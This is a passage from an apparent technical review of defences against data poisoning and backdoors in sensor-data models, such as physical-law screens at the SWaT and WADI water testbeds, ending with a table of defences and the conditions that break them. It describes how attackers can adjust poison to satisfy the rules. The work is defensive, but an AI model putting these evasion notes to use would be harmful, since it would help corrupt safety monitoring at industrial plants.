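Many battery-powered sensors use microcontrollers, such as those with Arm's Cortex-M4 processor, which typically have a few hundred kilobytes of working memory and one or two megabytes of storage. The image network that Lin and colleagues use has about 86 million parameters, which take up 345 MB at four bytes each. Every new expert adds about 2 MB, enough to fill the microcontroller's storage by itself. A small gateway computer such as a Raspberry Pi 4, which has 1 to 8 GB of memory, could hold the whole model. Lin and colleagues measured their method's computing requirements on an RTX 3090, a powerful desktop graphics card.

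Foundation models for sensors are also large by these standards. In Wen and Chen's tests, MOMENT-small took up 138 MB, about 10,000 times as much as the 13.8 KB autoencoder that outperformed it. MOMENT-small took 13.4 milliseconds to process one window on a graphics card, while the autoencoder took 0.3 milliseconds.

But the defence can run on a server instead of the sensor. The pump monitor produces 180 numbers a minute, or about 1 MB a day at four bytes each, which the device can easily send. The server can then filter the data, train the model and send back a small detector, so the device's limits matter very little for any defence that acts before, during or after training. Even a slow check on live inputs, such as STRIP, would keep up with one window a minute.

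Using a server works less well for raw vibration data, because a sensor that takes 20,000 readings a second produces about 7 GB a day, which is a lot to send over a weak wireless link. It doesn't work at all if the owners refuse to share their data, as in federated learning. These conclusions are inferred from published sizes and timings, and a real device might have other bottlenecks.

### Physical laws as a defence

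Sensor data also have an advantage over images because readings from different sensors should agree in ways that parts of a photograph need not. For example, if a pump is running and its valves are open, water should be flowing.

Nijsse and colleagues used such relations to screen training data. Their method takes a clean recording and looks for two kinds of rule. One links a pump or valve to the flow it should produce. The other links the change in a tank's level, $\Delta L$, to the measured flows $F_j$:

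$$r = \Delta L - \Big(\sum_j a_j F_j + c\Big)$$

The method estimates the constants $a_j$ and $c$ from the recording. If the readings have not been tampered with, $r$ should be close to zero. A row of readings breaks the rule if $r$ is more than 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of its values in a separate clean sample. If more than 1% of a client's rows break any rule, the server leaves that client out of the training round.

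The screen was tested in simulated federated learning, mostly with ten clients, up to three of them malicious. In one attack, the malicious clients shifted the pump and valve signals by five minutes relative to the flows. Each signal looked normal by itself, but pumps appeared to run without moving water. At SWaT, the screen rejected all 60 fabricated batches. It rejected none of 25 honest batches from three water datasets. This is encouraging, but even if the batches were independent, the result would be consistent with a true rejection rate of up to about 11% for honest batches. The clients at each site also held consecutive pieces of one recording, so their data differed less than data from separate plants would.

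The rules can check only what a plant measures. At SWaT, Nijsse and colleagues first tried five rules, which caught 12 of 35 recorded attacks and missed one that lasted ten hours. They then chose a set of nine, which caught 20. At WADI, a water-distribution testbed with less complete metering, the rules caught three of 14 attacks. In a boiler and turbine system, the method found so few useful relations that it accepted every batch.

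An attacker who knows the rules can also adjust the poison to satisfy them. At SWaT, 38 of 60 batches passed after adjustment. The defence still removed 78% of the damage on average across five ways of combining updates, partly because the adjustments weakened the poison. One adjusted batch contained a flow of −62 cubic metres an hour. A lower limit on the flow meter's readings would have caught it, though the attacker could have adjusted the poison to meet that limit too.

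The 1% allowance is a serious gap for backdoors because it would let through 100 bad windows in 10,000, and Spelter and colleagues planted a backdoor in a traffic detector with a far smaller share of poison. Removing each row that breaks a rule would be safer than accepting or rejecting whole batches, and with nine rules it would discard only about 0.4% of honest rows. Nijsse and colleagues tested poisoning without a trigger, so the method is untested against backdoors.

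Physical rules can also take little effort to write and little computation to run. *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) used a language model to write about twenty rules for a simulated water network and check each one against a year of normal data. The detector scored an F1 of 0.878 on a set of attacks, compared with 0.504 for the best of six standard methods. It processed three months of hourly readings in 33 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

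In one of those attacks, the attacker replayed old pressure readings from a pumping station, and the live readings at the neighbouring station exposed the replay. But when an attacker changed a tank-level reading on its way to the controller and the reading stayed within its normal range, the alarm was on for only 19% of the attack. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues built the detector to monitor a running plant. A company could apply the same rules to its training data, but this is untested.

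Redundant sensors help only if the attacker cannot control them all. Kravchik and colleagues point out that such sensors usually share a location, physical protection and a supplier, so they guard against breakdowns better than against attacks. A second vibration sensor on the pump should therefore have its own wiring and come from a different manufacturer.

Since the pump's pressure and flow may not change when a bearing starts to fail, bearing temperature might be a more useful check. While the attacker was faking a failing bearing on a healthy pump, the temperature would probably stay normal, and the contradiction could reveal the poison before training. (This is inferred, and some bearings may become noisy well before they become hot.)

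In network traffic data, packet counts, byte counts and averages are mathematically related, so inconsistent values can expose an attacker who edits stored records. This check misses an attacker who plants the trigger by sending real packets, because the values computed from those packets are consistent.

The table also includes three earlier findings. Clean channels can dilute the signal from poisoned ones, loss-based methods can fail in forecasting, and small leaks add up in long-running federated training.

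| Defence | Assumption | Data property that breaks it | Status of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on permitted labels | Poison carries a label that the task does not permit | "Normal" and "faulty" recur in every period | Inferred |
| Separate experts | Few experts can output the target label | Every expert can output "normal" | Inferred |
| Distrusting the tighter group | Poison is more uniform than clean data | Steady running is more uniform than start-ups | Inferred |
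| Activation clustering | Clean and poisoned examples form separate groups | The groups can overlap, and healthy machines have several operating modes | Overlap tested on IoT sensor data; effect of operating modes inferred |
| Filtering whole windows | The trigger affects enough of each example | The attacker alters only some channels | Tested in forecasting |
| Anti-backdoor learning | Networks learn poison before clean data | Forecasts are continuous and training windows overlap | Tested in forecasting; the method worked on labelled time series |
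| Visible decoy | A conspicuous pattern overpowers a faint trigger | A large signal can imitate a fault or exceed physical limits | Untested |
| Clustering features from a frozen backbone | Pre-trained features make poison stand out | Sensor models vary in quality from one machine to another | Mixed results in monitoring tests; untested for finding poison |
| Comparison with past data | Clean data stay similar | Seasons, wear and dirty probes change the readings | Tested for gradual poisoning without a trigger; inferred for backdoors |
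| Fine-tuning, NAD and PDB | Trusted clean data are available | Certification is slow and faults are rare | Inferred |
| Filtering each federated round | A few missed updates do little harm | Training continues for years | Tested on images; untested on sensor data |
| Large models on the device | There is enough memory and computing power | Microcontrollers have very little of either | Inferred; a server often solves it |
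| Physical-consistency checks | Poison contradicts measured relations | Some processes lack meters, and some poison obeys the rules | Tested for poisoning without a trigger; untested for backdoors |
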